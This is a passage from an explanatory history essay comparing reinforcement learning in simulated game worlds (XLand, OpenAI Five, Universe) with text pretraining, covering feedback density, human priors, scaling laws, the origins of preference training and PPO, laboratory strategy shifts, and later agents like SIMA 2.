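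*Kinetix* (2024) widened the range of tasks by training an agent on randomly generated problems in a two-dimensional world, where it controlled whatever motors and thrusters each problem contained. The agent could solve some hand-made levels it had never seen, and further training let it solve difficult ones that it could not solve before. Controlling many different machines is a bigger change than chasing spheres of a different colour, but the machines all used the same simulated physics, so this result, too, covers only new tasks within one simulator.

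One notable step from simulation to the physical world came in 2019, when OpenAI trained a network in simulation to solve a Rubik's cube with a robot hand. As Stooke and colleagues describe it, training began with a narrow range of simulated conditions, which the program widened whenever the network did well at the edges of that range. The method closely resembled the way XLand chose tasks. But the simulator modelled the same hand and cube that the network would control in reality, and the network learned only that skill. The result shows that enough variation can prepare an agent for a real version of a task it has practised. General ability would also require handling tasks that nobody has simulated for the agent.

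SIMA 2, a later agent from Google DeepMind, succeeded in games it had not trained on, but it was built on a language model, so its success cannot show what varied play alone would have achieved. By then, some of AdA's creators had stopped insisting that agents learn from scratch. In *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), including four members of the AdA team, still wanted systems that would keep finding new things to learn, but proposed building them on top of foundation models, which had already learned from internet-scale data.

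## Why predicting text overtook learning in simulated worlds

When DeepMind presented XLand in July 2021, GPT-3 was already a year old. XLand's agents could chase, hide and build ramps in a world of coloured shapes. GPT-3 could translate, answer trivia questions and do three-digit arithmetic, though OpenAI had not trained it specifically for any of these tasks. GPT-3 had never acted in a world, yet it was much closer than XLand's agents to handling whatever people asked of it, which counted against the speed claim. Researchers have offered several overlapping explanations, some with much better evidence than others.

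### How much the feedback tells the learner

In a ten-minute episode, an agent acting at the rate of DeepMind's Labyrinth agents makes 9,000 decisions. If it learns only at the end whether it succeeded, that result carries at most one bit of information about which decisions were good, as does a win or a loss in self-play.

If each word counts as one token, the unit that a language model predicts, then 9,000 words of text give the model 9,000 predictions to learn from. After each prediction, the model receives the correct token, which provides −log₂ p bits of information if the model had given it a probability of p. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025) estimates this at up to 16 bits per token at the start of training and about 3 for most of it. Even at 3 bits per token, the text provides 27,000 bits.

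The difference is larger still for an untrained model. An essay from the Dwarkesh Podcast uses the example of completing "The sky is". An untrained model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens gives "blue" a probability of about 1 in 100,000, so seeing the right word provides 16.6 bits of information. If the model instead guessed a word and received only "right" or "wrong", it would get about 0.0002 bits per guess, because it would nearly always be wrong. According to the essay, each tenfold improvement in the success rate takes roughly the same amount of computation. A model trained only on right-or-wrong feedback would therefore spend most of its training at success rates so low that the feedback provides almost no information.

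Hilton, Tang and Schulman (2023), in *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning*, tested a related difficulty, working out which action earned a reward. Their agent labelled handwritten digits and got a reward of 1 for each correct label. They made the training algorithm spread the credit for each reward over a longer and longer period of earlier actions. The number of attempts needed to reach 99% accuracy rose roughly linearly with the length of this period, though the fit was worse for short periods. The digits and rewards didn't change, so the extra attempts came from the difficulty of telling which action had earned each reward.

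The calculation of one bit against 27,000 assumes a single result per episode, but few of the game-playing agents had to rely on that. XLand's agents could earn a point at every step, and *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) reports that extra rewards for things like collecting resources were important in training OpenAI Five. A reward of 0 or 1 at every step could provide at most 9,000 bits over the episode, though the actual amount would be much lower because successive rewards are often the same.

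The figure for text is also an upper limit. Patel calculated that the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 can store in its weights only about 0.07 bits per token of its training text. At that rate it could store about 630 bits from our 9,000 words, which is still far more than one bit.

Some bits are also more useful than others. Most of what a model learns from the exact wording of a hasty web comment is useless, while success or failure always bears on the task. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) uses this to explain why reinforcement learning can improve a pretrained language model in as few as ten training steps. But the essay accepts that an agent starting from nothing needs far more bits than rewards provide, and that giving it a larger network adds capacity without adding information to fill it.

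More importantly, the calculation applies to learning from reward, not to simulated worlds in general. An agent in a maze sees a new image at every step, and it can learn by predicting that image just as a language model learns by predicting a word. Hermann and colleagues' agent began to learn words only when it was trained to make predictions as well as to earn rewards. Scarce feedback is thus a serious problem for the reward claim, but it can't explain why predicting text did better than predicting what happens in a virtual room.

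### Text that people had already written

The final XLand agents each took 200 billion steps, and GPT-3 trained on 300 billion tokens, so the amount of data can't explain why predicting text overtook learning in simulated worlds either. GPT-3's data covered more of human life than XLand's did.

Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) introduced GPT-3 in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*. They took most of its training text from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. They trained a program to recognise pages that resembled higher-quality collections, and used it to cut 45 terabytes of text to 570 gigabytes. They added books, Wikipedia and pages that people had linked to. Preparing the data took some engineering, but nobody had to write any of the text for GPT-3, and training used less than half of the filtered Common Crawl pages.

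Someone has to build whatever an agent learns about in a virtual world. OpenAI's Universe reused a thousand existing games, but only a hundred came with a usable reward. DeepMind's Playroom needed about two years' worth of recorded human play to produce language with a vocabulary of about 550 words. Richer worlds also take more computing power to run. Berner and colleagues trained OpenAI Five on lists of numbers instead of images because drawing every frame would have multiplied the project's computing needs many times over.

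Defenders of simulation can point out that a simulator can keep producing training data, whereas the supply of text is finite. The Decoder reports that researchers at Meta and New York University have warned that high-quality text is quickly running out. The shortage may well matter for what happens next, but it was not a constraint in 2020, when OpenAI had more text than it used.

Plentiful data and dense feedback are not enough by themselves, as video shows. Yang, Walker and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *Position* that video is also abundant on the internet, and that models can learn from it by predicting frames. Video also contains information about the physical world that is hard to put into words. Yet by then language models had had a large effect on the world, while video generation had remained mostly a tool for entertainment. One plausible reason is that people write to explain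 things. A repair manual states which valve to close and why, while a video of the same repair includes a lot of irrelevant detail and leaves the viewer to work out the reason.

### What people bring to a new game

A person usually makes progress in an unfamiliar game within minutes, while OpenAI Five needed 45,000 years of play to master one. *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games* (Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) examined how much of this advantage comes from what people already know.

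Researchers had forty people play a small game in which a robot has to climb ladders to reach a princess. Without instructions, the players finished in just under a minute on average, with about 3,000 key presses. The researchers then changed the textures so that nothing looked like a ladder, a fire or a princess, without changing the game itself. Another forty people took two minutes and 6,500 key presses. A reinforcement learning agent designed to explore when rewards are rare took about 4 million actions in both versions. It had no prior knowledge of ladders, so disguising them didn't slow it down.

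The main experiment used a larger game with a key, a door, spikes and an enemy, and 120 people played each version. The table shows averages.

| What players saw | Minutes to finish | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| The original game | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| Plain coloured blocks in place of objects | 4.3 | 11.1 |
| Misleading objects, such as coins and ice cream in place of enemies and spikes | 6.1 | 13.7 |
| Plain blocks hidden among dummy blocks of different colours | 7.7 | 20.2 |
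| Empty space that looked like platforms and ladders | 4.7 | 10.7 |
| The same, with every platform and ladder looking different | 7.6 | 14.8 |
| None of these cues | 20 | 40 |

In the original game, nearly everyone went to the key before the door. When both were plain blocks, only 42 of the 120 players did. Without any of the cues, people wandered almost at random, and many gave up even after the researchers more than doubled the pay. If the slower players quit, the 20-minute average may understate the difficulty.

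Dubey and colleagues also checked whether the altered games were just harder to see. They tested an agent on similar versions of the small game, because agents of the time could not handle the large one. Its performance hardly changed except when similar things no longer looked alike, which roughly doubled the number of actions it needed. The agent's network was built to treat similar patches of an image as similar things, so this was the one change that removed prior knowledge the agent had.

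Prior knowledge doesn't explain all of the human advantage. At the pace of the small game, 20 minutes is about 60,000 key presses, far fewer than the agent's 4 million, and these people were playing a larger game. They still knew, though, that things fall and that the left arrow moves a character left. Even the researchers found their own game extremely hard when they also reversed gravity and scrambled the keys. Prior knowledge doesn't always help, either. In another small game with hidden rewards, people went straight to the princess, and an agent moving at random collected almost four times as much.

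A larger network would not have made up for what the agents didn't know. Hilton and colleagues extrapolated from their results on the shooting game StarPilot and estimated that even an infinitely wide network would need about 10,000 times as much play as a person to reach the same score. Their rough estimate for Dota 2 was 100 to 1,000 times as much. They expected pretraining to narrow the gap.

Text can supply some of the missing knowledge, since people have written many times that keys open doors and that spikes hurt. But the table suggests that players relied even more on noticing separate objects and expecting similar things to behave alike, which babies learn by looking, long before they can read. Dubey and colleagues' experiment is therefore strong evidence that starting from nothing was a handicap, but only indirect evidence that learning from text was the right way to fix it. The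 case for text is stronger for operating a web page, where the relevant knowledge is mostly in words, and Andrej Karpathy came to a similar view of his own web agents.

### Forecasting what a larger model will do

A laboratory will spend more readily on a large model if it can predict the result. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, gave language researchers a way to do this. They found that a model's loss falls as a power law in the size of the model, the amount of text and the computing power used in training. For computing power C, the law has the form

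L = (C₀/C)^α

where C₀ and α are constants that researchers estimate from smaller models. If α is 0.05, for example, every tenfold increase in computing power lowers the loss by about 11%. Some of these trends held over more than seven orders of magnitude. Jared Kaplan and Sam McCandlish predicted that a giant model would keep improving, and OpenAI used their laws to choose GPT-3's size and data. Brown and colleagues then found that the trend continued for another two orders of magnitude with little change.

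The scaling laws also included a rule for dividing computing power between a larger model and more text, and this part was wrong. Kaplan and colleagues estimated that the best model size grew roughly as C^0.73, where C is computing power. A more careful study in 2022 by Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind put the exponent at about 0.5. With 100 times the computing power, the first estimate implies a model 29 times as large trained on only 3.5 times as much text, while the second implies ten times as much of each. OpenAI had followed the earlier rule, so GPT-3 was too large for the amount of text it was trained on. But the most important forecast, that more computing power would lower the loss, proved correct.

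Reinforcement learning had no equivalent, because game scores rise unevenly. In StarPilot, an agent needs some skill at aiming and dodging to score 5 or 10, but not much more to reach 15 or 20. Hilton and colleagues got around this by measuring an agent's skill in units of computation. An agent's intrinsic performance, I, is the least computing power with which any network in the same family could learn to score as well. They found that

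I^(−β) = (N₀/N)^a + (E₀/E)^b

where N is the number of parameters, E is the number of interactions with the game, and the other symbols are constants for each game. This is nearly the law for language models, with I^(−β) in place of the loss.

Kaplan and colleagues' law predicts how low the loss will be, but in most games Hilton and colleagues' law can't predict the score, because nobody knows what score a new level of intrinsic performance will bring. It does help divide a budget between a larger network and more play. Hilton and colleagues' exponents for the best network size ranged from about 0.4 to 0.8, which includes both figures for language, but they thought the measurements were too uncertain to show whether the true value is 0.5 everywhere. The networks for the games were consistently smaller than language models trained with the same computing power, sometimes by several orders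 of magnitude.

Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, found a measure that does allow forecasts. They compared pairs of agents on the same set of levels, counted the higher score on each level as a win, and calculated ratings like those of chess players. The ratings rose steadily with the logarithm of computing power. In StarPilot, an agent trained with ten times the computing power of another would beat it on about four levels out of five. Laws based on smaller training runs predicted the ratings well at ten times the computing power of those runs. At 100 times, the agents fell short of the forecast by the equivalent of about 11 percentage points in win rate. Forecasts of the average score were much worse.

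This is good evidence that predictable progress in simulated worlds is possible, but it came six years after the laws for text and covers only two games and one learning algorithm. In Craftax, the dungeon game, smaller networks briefly overtook larger ones because agents stopped fighting, which they had already learned to do, while they learned to enter the dungeon. Zheng and colleagues concluded that no single law is likely to fit every world. A forecast for one algorithm also can't be used to predict the results of a better one. Their best agent scored 54% in Craftax after 135 billion steps, whereas Cornelisse's small network earned 71% of the maximum reward after 20 billion.

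Forecasts for language models have limits too. In 2020, OpenAI could predict how well a larger model would guess the next word, but not which new abilities it would have. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (Hu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) notes that the loss, which measures the error in those guesses, may fall smoothly while performance on individual tasks improves, levels off or gets worse.

There is also some dispute about whether these laws come from text itself. In *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026) predicted how fast the loss falls with more data. They used two properties of language: how quickly the connection between two tokens weakens with distance, and how much more predictable the next token becomes with more context. But in *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026) found scaling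 laws in networks that predicted random walks on a graph, even when the data had no power-law pattern. If prediction alone is enough, an agent that learned to predict a simulated world might also have followed a scaling law.

### One model for many tasks

Before GPT-3, researchers usually adapted a pretrained model to each new task by training it on thousands of labelled examples. Brown and colleagues instead put the task in the prompt, the text that the model continues, and left the network's weights unchanged. The prompt might contain an instruction, one example, or between 10 and 100 examples, followed by a new case to complete.

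On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, GPT-3 scored 64% with no examples, 68% with one and 71% with many, which beat systems trained specially for such questions. On LAMBADA, which asks for the last word of a passage, the previous best score was 68%. GPT-3 scored 76% without examples, and 86% when examples in a fill-in-the-blank format showed that the answer had to be a single word.

GPT-3's failures were as uneven as its successes. It did little better than chance at judging whether a word had the same meaning in two sentences, and it could almost never work out a word spelled backwards. But anyone could now try a new task by describing it. By contrast, an XLand agent took its goals in a special code, and giving OpenAI Five a new task would have required a new simulator, a new reward and months of training. According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, DeepMind had hoped that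 practice at one Atari game would help its agents with others, but found that it usually hindered them.

The Initiative also notes that users of GPT-3 and its successors kept finding abilities the developers hadn't known about. These discoveries made each model useful to people the developers had never thought of, and they are the main reason to treat GPT-3 as the turning point.

Brown and colleagues were unsure whether GPT-3 learned new tasks from its prompts or recognised tasks it had seen in training. It had plainly learned to translate in training, but more likely learned to use made-up words from the prompt. Learning without any change to the weights was not unique to text either, since DeepMind's AdA later did it in XLand. But AdA lacked a training set that included trivia, translation and arithmetic. GPT-3's breadth came largely from the breadth of its text, so that breadth is less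 a separate reason for the success of text prediction than the most visible effect of the supply of data.

Brown and colleagues expected to need other methods besides prediction, including reinforcement learning and training on images. They noted that their training treated every token as equally important and gave the model no experience of the physical world.

### Whether virtual worlds had a comparable trial

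Perhaps predicting text overtook learning in simulated worlds only because it got more computing power. OpenAI published how much computation it used for both its Dota agent and GPT-3, in petaflop/s-days. A petaflop/s-day is 10¹⁵ operations per second for one day.

| Model | Parameters | Training compute (petaflop/s-days) |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Five | 159 million | 770 |
| GPT-3, 2.7-billion version | 2.7 billion | 55 |
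| GPT-3, 13-billion version | 13 billion | 268 |
| GPT-3, full size | 175 billion | 3,640 |

GPT-3 used nearly five times as much computing power as OpenAI Five, which is not a huge difference for a network about 1,100 times as large. Its smaller versions are a better comparison. The 2.7-billion-parameter version used about 7% of OpenAI Five's computing power and beat the previous best score on LAMBADA when given examples to follow. If a lack of computing power had held the Dota agent back, we would not expect a language model to become so versatile with a fraction as much.

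Game-playing AI had not generally lacked computing power. Epoch AI's *Large-Scale AI Models* (2024) records that the first models trained with 10²³ operations, about a third of GPT-3's total, played games. But by October 2024, 198 of the 221 models known to have passed that level were language models. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* lists more than 30 models trained with over 10²⁵ operations, a threshold about 150 times OpenAI Five's total.

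However, OpenAI Five used its computing power on one game. Testing whether training across many different worlds produces general ability would have required a similar amount, and nobody appears to have used that much. AdA's largest network had only 265 million parameters. Even in October 2026, Zheng and colleagues' largest runs used 10¹⁹ operations, about one thirty-thousandth of GPT-3's total, and each covered a single game. So training in virtual worlds was fairly tested as a way to master a game, but not as a way to produce general ability.

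A larger trial might still have disappointed. AdA's largest network did worse than a much smaller one when trained from scratch, and its size became an advantage only with a teacher. Someone would also have had to pay to build the worlds, with no scaling law as evidence that the money would be well spent.

### Which causes have the best evidence

The evidence is strongest for the density of feedback, followed by prior knowledge. When researchers changed the feedback a learner received but kept its world the same, learning sped up or slowed down accordingly. Dubey and colleagues' experiment on prior knowledge was just as well controlled, but it measured what people lose when they can't use that knowledge, not what a network gains from reading.

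I would rank the supply of text third, although it probably did the most to make GPT-3 general. Denser feedback in XLand would mainly have taught agents more about XLand. I rank text supply no higher because XLand and GPT-3 differed in many other ways, and because the slower progress of video shows that abundance alone is not enough. Predictable returns come fourth because they help explain why OpenAI was willing to pay for GPT-3, but not why the model learned so much. Breadth of use comes next. It gave companies a strong reason to keep investing, but it was mostly a result of the training data. The weakest explanation is that virtual-world agents lacked computing power, since the smaller versions of GPT-3 used less than OpenAI Five.

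## How the laboratories changed course

In 2016, before GPT-3 or XLand existed, language did not look like the most promising path to AGI. OpenAI's technical goals, published that June, listed games, robots and language side by side. Ilya Sutskever, Greg Brockman, Sam Altman and Elon Musk wrote in them that there were promising algorithms for translation and for answering questions, but none for holding a conversation or following complex instructions. They planned to measure progress by how well a single agent achieved its user's goals across many environments, which is close to Legg and Hutter's definition of intelligence. Four years later OpenAI was selling access to a language model and closing its robotics team.

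### OpenAI, from Universe to GPT

In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, Brockman dates the idea behind Universe to November 2015, before the company existed, when the founders imagined training an AI on screen pixels, keyboard and mouse until it could take on any task. According to TeamDay's *John Schulman*, a summary of an interview, Schulman, another co-founder, later said Universe failed because the system was unwieldy and agents trained on many environments together did not generalise. By 2018 OpenAI had replaced Universe with a smaller library of old console games.

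OpenAI kept working on games but now put most of that effort into one, Dota. In a 2021 Gradient Dissent podcast interview, *What could make AI conscious?*, Wojciech Zaremba, the co-founder who ran robotics, says OpenAI wanted a game so complicated that nobody could deny the progress. Simulated humanoids had been walking for years, but none of that work carried over to real robots. Some colleagues had suspected that reinforcement learning was a dead end, and people told the Dota team that existing methods had no chance. To the team's surprise, those methods worked extremely well with enough computing power.

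Brockman described the same discovery in court in 2026, during Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. According to The Verge's *Brockman talks Dota 2*, he testified that the first Dota bot trained on 16 processor cores. Each week, he said, the team doubled the cores and the bot became twice as good, and "there was no limit". He didn't say how anyone measured "twice as good". PC Gamer's *Remember when OpenAI beat humans in Dota 2?* says OpenAI Five required 128,000 processor cores and 256 graphics chips. That is about 13 doublings from the original 16 cores. A filing by Musk's lawyers says that Musk helped get the computing power from Microsoft. Brockman testified that Dota was his own idea, whereas Zaremba had thought it was Musk's.

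OpenAI was working on text prediction at the same time as Dota. In November 2017, in Y Combinator's *Building Dota Bots That Beat Pros*, Brockman forecast that hardware would improve faster than people expected and that larger models would behave in qualitatively different ways. His example was a network that OpenAI had trained to predict the next character. GPT-1 followed in June 2018. It had 117 million parameters, was trained on books, and needed fine-tuning for each task. GPT-2, released in February 2019, had up to 1.5 billion parameters and could attempt some tasks without fine-tuning. OpenAI Five beat the Dota champions two months later, so for a while the company had two impressive lines of research and didn't need to choose between them.

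GPT-3 made the choice much easier. According to the essay *The Scaling Hypothesis*, most observers, including its author, had expected such a large increase in size to bring diminishing returns, but it didn't. Bob McGrew, later OpenAI's head of research, recalls in Sequoia Capital's *The Breakthroughs Needed for AGI Have Already Been Made* that the plan from then on was fairly obvious inside the company. OpenAI would start with text, scale up pretraining and add other kinds of input, such as images, until a model could use a computer, which had been Universe's goal.

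OpenAI closed the robotics team in October 2020, five months after announcing GPT-3, though the public learned of it only from Zaremba's interview the following July. The team had expected to go very far with reinforcement learning on data generated by its robots and simulators. Zaremba now believed that pretraining gave a model, in his figure of speech, "100X cheaper IQ points", and robotics had no equivalent of the text used for pretraining. Video might have served instead, but it needed orders of magnitude more computing power, and a model large enough to understand video might have been too slow to control a robot.

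Zaremba said he would probably have carried on if OpenAI had been a robotics company, but he would instead have hired people to operate robots, recorded a million of their movements and trained a model on the recordings. He was still interested in robots but no longer believed that an agent should begin by generating its own experience, the idea his work had shared with the bet on virtual worlds.

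### DeepMind's longer route

DeepMind had to change more, because it had rejected language at the start. *The Infinity Machine* reports that the company's business plan listed the idea that language is intelligence expressed among "mistaken yet highly influential hypotheses". DeepMind turned to games instead and chose Atari as its first challenge. In December 2013 its researchers showed a conference audience a program that had learned to play Breakout, according to Millicosm's *Book Review*.

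Demis Hassabis used to ask himself how much a machine would learn from reading all of Wikipedia. He thought it would learn a lot, but probably not that a dropped glass smashes, or how heavy the glass feels in the hand. He now thinks language is more grounded than he had assumed, partly because the people who test language models pass on their own experience of the world through their feedback. That can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-3 handled Patel and Pavlick's rotated worlds before OpenAI had trained it on anyone's feedback.

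Hassabis's second misjudgement was about how much information it takes to describe the range of possible human behaviour. He would have guessed something like 10⁵⁰ bits, far too many for any collection of text to cover, but the internet's roughly 14 trillion words turned out to capture most of it. He told Sebastian Mallaby, the book's author, that he would have expected a model trained on all those words to be "pathetic". Before GPT-3, this was a reasonable fear, and argument alone could not have settled the question.

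DeepMind's researchers changed direction before its managers reorganised the company. In December 2021, five months after XLand, DeepMind published Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters. In May 2022 it followed with Gato, a network of about 1.2 billion parameters that could play Atari games, caption images, chat, and stack blocks with a real robot arm. Gato covered 604 tasks with one set of weights, and DeepMind presented it as a generalist agent.

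DeepMind trained Gato almost entirely by prediction rather than by trial and error. It converted text, images and recordings of behaviour into sequences of tokens and trained the network to predict the next token, as OpenAI had done with text. Many of the recordings came from specialist agents that had mastered their games through reinforcement learning. Gato's ability to play those games therefore depended on the older method, which had become a source of training data for the newer one.

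DeepMind changed course after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. A publisher's summary of *The Infinity Machine* says the launch "blindsided" the company. AI Book Review quotes Hassabis as saying "This is wartime," and reports that Google and DeepMind's early chatbots, Sparrow and Bard, either went unreleased or fell short of their goals. In April 2023 Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other large AI laboratory, under Hassabis.

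Hassabis ran the merged laboratory using a method from his years as a video game designer. According to TBPN Digest's *Sebastian Mallaby on 'The Infinity Machine'* (2026), he moved researchers from their own projects into "strike teams" that shared code and worked towards a set goal. Within two and a half years, Google's Gemini models had overtaken OpenAI's on benchmarks, so DeepMind's late start put it behind only for a time.

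### How XLand looked in 2021

XLand appeared in the middle of this change, and some people who followed AI safety saw it as the start of something comparable to GPT-3. In a forum discussion of the paper that July, one reader compared XLand's agents to GPT-1. The reader predicted that two more papers and a few orders of magnitude more computing power would produce the equivalent of GPT-3 for agents that pursue goals, and found this frightening.

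Another commenter thought researchers had now built AGI, though a very poor one that was nowhere near human level. The commenter also thought they already knew enough to train one system with both GPT-3's knowledge and the skills of game-playing agents, and that the open questions were time and money. A third suggested treating the real world as one more game, with people deciding the reward. Someone else asked how much computation the agents had used compared with GPT-3 and AlphaZero, but nobody in the discussion had the figure.

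These were quick reactions from a handful of people, at least one of whom joked about confirmation bias, but they included a forecast that can be checked. The next major paper in the series introduced AdA, which was far smaller than GPT-3 and operated only in XLand. No agent trained from scratch in virtual worlds later had an effect like GPT-3's. The other two comments were closer to what happened. Developers combined language models with skills from games, and people began to decide the reward, although mostly for chatbots.

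### From simulated bodies to chat

The algorithm that trained those chatbots dates from the years when the laboratories were training agents in games. Schulman and four colleagues at OpenAI introduced proximal policy optimisation (PPO) in July 2017 and tested it on simulated robots and Atari games. OpenAI later used it to train OpenAI Five and the hide-and-seek agents.

PPO deals with a weakness of the actor-critic method. A few lucky results can push the network to change its behaviour too much, and it may then collect worse experience and never recover. PPO therefore limits how much the network gains from changing the probability of an action. For each action it maximises

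min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A)

Here A is the advantage, as before, and ρ is the action's new probability divided by its old one. The clip function keeps ρ between two limits, 0.8 and 1.2 if ε is 0.2. Suppose an agent had a 0.5 probability of turning left at a junction, and turning left went better than expected. Training raises that probability, but the formula gives no further gain beyond 0.6. The agent then has to collect new experience before training can raise the probability further.

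Reinforcement learning applies to language models as well as mazes. The situation is the prompt plus the text so far, the action is the next token, and an episode is a complete reply. But a reply doesn't come with a score, so OpenAI also needed a source of reward.

That too came from simulated bodies. In 2017 Paul Christiano at OpenAI, with colleagues there and at DeepMind, including Shane Legg, wanted a simulated one-legged robot to do a backflip. Nobody could easily write down a reward for a good backflip, but anyone can recognise one. The researchers showed people pairs of clips lasting a second or two and asked which was better. A second network, the reward model, learned to give each clip a total reward that would predict these choices:

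P(first clip preferred) = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂))

If the model gives the first clip a total of 2 and the second a total of 1, it predicts that a person will prefer the first about 73% of the time. The robot learned its backflip from about 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of a person's time. The same method worked on several Atari games.

Judging a summary is a similar problem, since people can tell good from bad without being able to define the difference. OpenAI applied the method to GPT-2 in 2019 and to summaries in 2020. Zaremba told Gradient Dissent that the motive was safety, because researchers wanted a way to put human values into a model, and that the work also improved capabilities. In early 2022 OpenAI used preferences and PPO to train InstructGPT to follow instructions. People preferred the answers of a version with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original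 GPT-3, which was more than 100 times as large. ChatGPT came out that November, and Patel notes in *John Schulman* that Schulman led its creation.

An untrained robot starts by flailing, and people's comparisons have to guide it from there to useful behavior. A language model can already write plausible answers after pretraining, so the comparisons only have to pick out the better ones. OpenAI also subtracted a penalty from the reward when the model drifted too far from its earlier way of writing. The game agents had not needed this penalty because they started with no skills to preserve.

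Researchers moved to language models along with the methods. Jakub Pachocki, who trained the first Dota bot, became OpenAI's chief scientist in 2024. Ashvin Nair came from robotics research at Berkeley and interned at OpenAI in 2017, during the Dota project. Latent Space's *State of RL/Reasoning* credits him with later work on reinforcement learning for GPT-4o and for the reasoning models o1 and o3. McGrew told Sequoia Capital that some ideas from the robotics project also went into language models, though he didn't name them.

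### Karpathy's "misstep"

In October 2025 Andrej Karpathy, who had been at OpenAI in its first years, told Patel that the whole turn to reinforcement learning on games had been "a misstep", including DeepMind's Atari work, OpenAI's early projects and his own. He said he had always doubted that games would lead to AGI and had wanted something more like an accountant, a system that did useful work in the real digital world. So he chose web pages for his part of Universe, but he now thinks it was too early for anyone to be working on that project.

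Karpathy's explanation is that an agent needs good internal representations before reward can teach it much, and that language models get them from pretraining. He said agents had become much more competent because developers now built them on top of language models, though he thought they still could not do the work of an employee or an intern. When Patel objected that animals seem to learn everything at once, Karpathy answered that a newborn zebra runs after its mother within minutes, so evolution must have supplied most of the skill. He called pretraining a "crappy evolution", the version of that head start that engineers know how to build.

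Brockman is the most prominent defender of the other view. He says Dota taught OpenAI that more computing power would keep bringing progress, and that the company based its later strategy on that lesson. When Stratechery asked him whether OpenAI could have come about in any other way, he said he saw no other route to where it is now, though he was talking about the company's whole history, not games in particular. Zaremba says more modestly that he doesn't regret the robotics work and that it gave other projects plenty of insights.

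Karpathy and Brockman were both speaking in hindsight. Karpathy's advice to get the language model first would have been hard to follow in 2013, four years before the transformer, and few people in 2016 could have said what a language model would be good for. Brockman described Dota's importance while testifying in a lawsuit about OpenAI's history, and people rarely remember their large projects as detours. The lesson about scale could also have come from text, where Kaplan and colleagues measured the effect directly. Their measurements were far more precise than the remark that a bot got "twice as good".

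Schulman's recollections partly support each side. TeamDay reports that he told Patel a few people could, with full hindsight, have built something close to GPT-3.5 in 2018 or 2019. If so, OpenAI Five was not a necessary step. But Schulman also calls Universe a deeply correct idea, and his hypothetical team would have needed to know about training on preferences, which researchers had worked out on simulated robots and Atari games. Those researchers might have invented it on text instead. Simulated robots were a quick and cheap place to try it, which was a good reason to use them but does not show that AGI had to begin there.

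### What moved them

Revenue is a poor explanation for OpenAI's switch. RobotShop's *OpenAI disbands its robotics research team* suggests that the closure reflected "economic and commercial realities", and OpenAI had begun selling access to GPT-3 a few months earlier. But the company had trained three generations of GPT before it had a product to sell, and McGrew says it had never pursued robotics for commercial reasons. Expected revenue may have mattered more. Zaremba spoke in the same interview of AI becoming a multi-trillion-dollar industry, but he gave data, not sales, as his reason for closing the team.

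Commercial pressure explains much more of the change at DeepMind. Its researchers were already taking language models seriously a year before ChatGPT, as Gopher shows, but the merger, the strike teams and the talk of war all came after a competitor's product threatened Google.

Fashion explains the start of the game era better than its end. Karpathy describes a few years in which everyone was doing reinforcement learning on games, and Schulman says that early OpenAI modelled its way of working on DeepMind's. But OpenAI turned away from this work before doubt about reinforcement learning became widespread. A timeline from the newsletter Interconnects dates that doubt to 2023, more than two years after OpenAI's robotics team had closed, and the revival of reinforcement learning to 2024.

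Hardware made both approaches possible, so it can't by itself explain why laboratories moved from one to the other, but its scarcity did force them to choose. Brockman made the same argument in 2026 about Sora, OpenAI's cancelled video generator. He said in Big Technology's *OpenAI President Greg Brockman* that it is very hard to sustain two separate lines of models when computing power is limited. Zaremba's comparison of text with video was also about limited computing power, since a word, unlike a video frame, carries a lot of information in a few bits.

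OpenAI Five, the Dota agent, eventually used about 800 times as much computation as GPT-1, whose training OpenAI put at 0.96 petaflop/s-days. If OpenAI had simply backed the project that already had the most resources, it would have favoured Dota. It gave the language models larger budgets because they improved with each increase in size and did things that nobody had trained them to do, while the Dota agent still played only Dota.

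## Virtual-world agents built on language models

Language models received larger budgets, but researchers kept building agents for virtual worlds. Most of these agents now started from a pretrained model instead of an untrained network, which changed the evidence needed to support the grounding and breadth claims. If understanding requires acting in a world, as the grounding claim holds, practice in one should give a pretrained model something that its other data had not. The breadth claim became easier to satisfy, because varied practice only had to add to what the model already knew.

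### Minecraft bots and the first SIMA

VPT, from 2022, learned to play Minecraft through pretraining on unlabelled online videos of people playing, rather than text. *Lumine* (2025), a paper from the Chinese company ByteDance, compares agents and credits VPT with completing tasks that take a person about 20 minutes. VPT played in real time with a keyboard and mouse, but it could not follow instructions.

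The Decoder's *Deepmind's latest AI agent learns by exploring unfamiliar games and AI-built worlds* describes Voyager, from 2023, as a Minecraft bot that used GPT-4 to learn from gameplay. Voyager could follow instructions, but it reasoned in words before each step, which made it too slow for real time. It controlled the game through programming commands instead of looking at the screen and pressing keys.

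In March 2024, Google DeepMind (2024) presented SIMA as a shift from agents for individual games to a general agent that people could instruct. SIMA played many games from the screen with a keyboard and mouse, and followed hundreds of simple instructions such as "Go to the campfire". Most of its tasks took no more than about ten seconds. It used pretrained networks for vision but learned language from scratch, so its vocabulary was limited to the words people had used to label its training recordings.

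### How SIMA 2 learned to play

Google DeepMind (2025) announced SIMA 2, the successor to SIMA, on 13 November 2025, and a technical report followed in December. The new agent is a version of Gemini Flash-Lite, a small, fast model in Google's Gemini family, trained further on games (SIMA Team, 2025).

The agent receives an instruction and a stream of images from the screen, and responds in text. A program turns some of that text into key presses, mouse clicks and mouse movements. Because actions are written as text, the same model can also talk to the player or reason privately before it moves. When a player told it to go to the house coloured like a ripe tomato, it worked out that this meant the red house and walked there.

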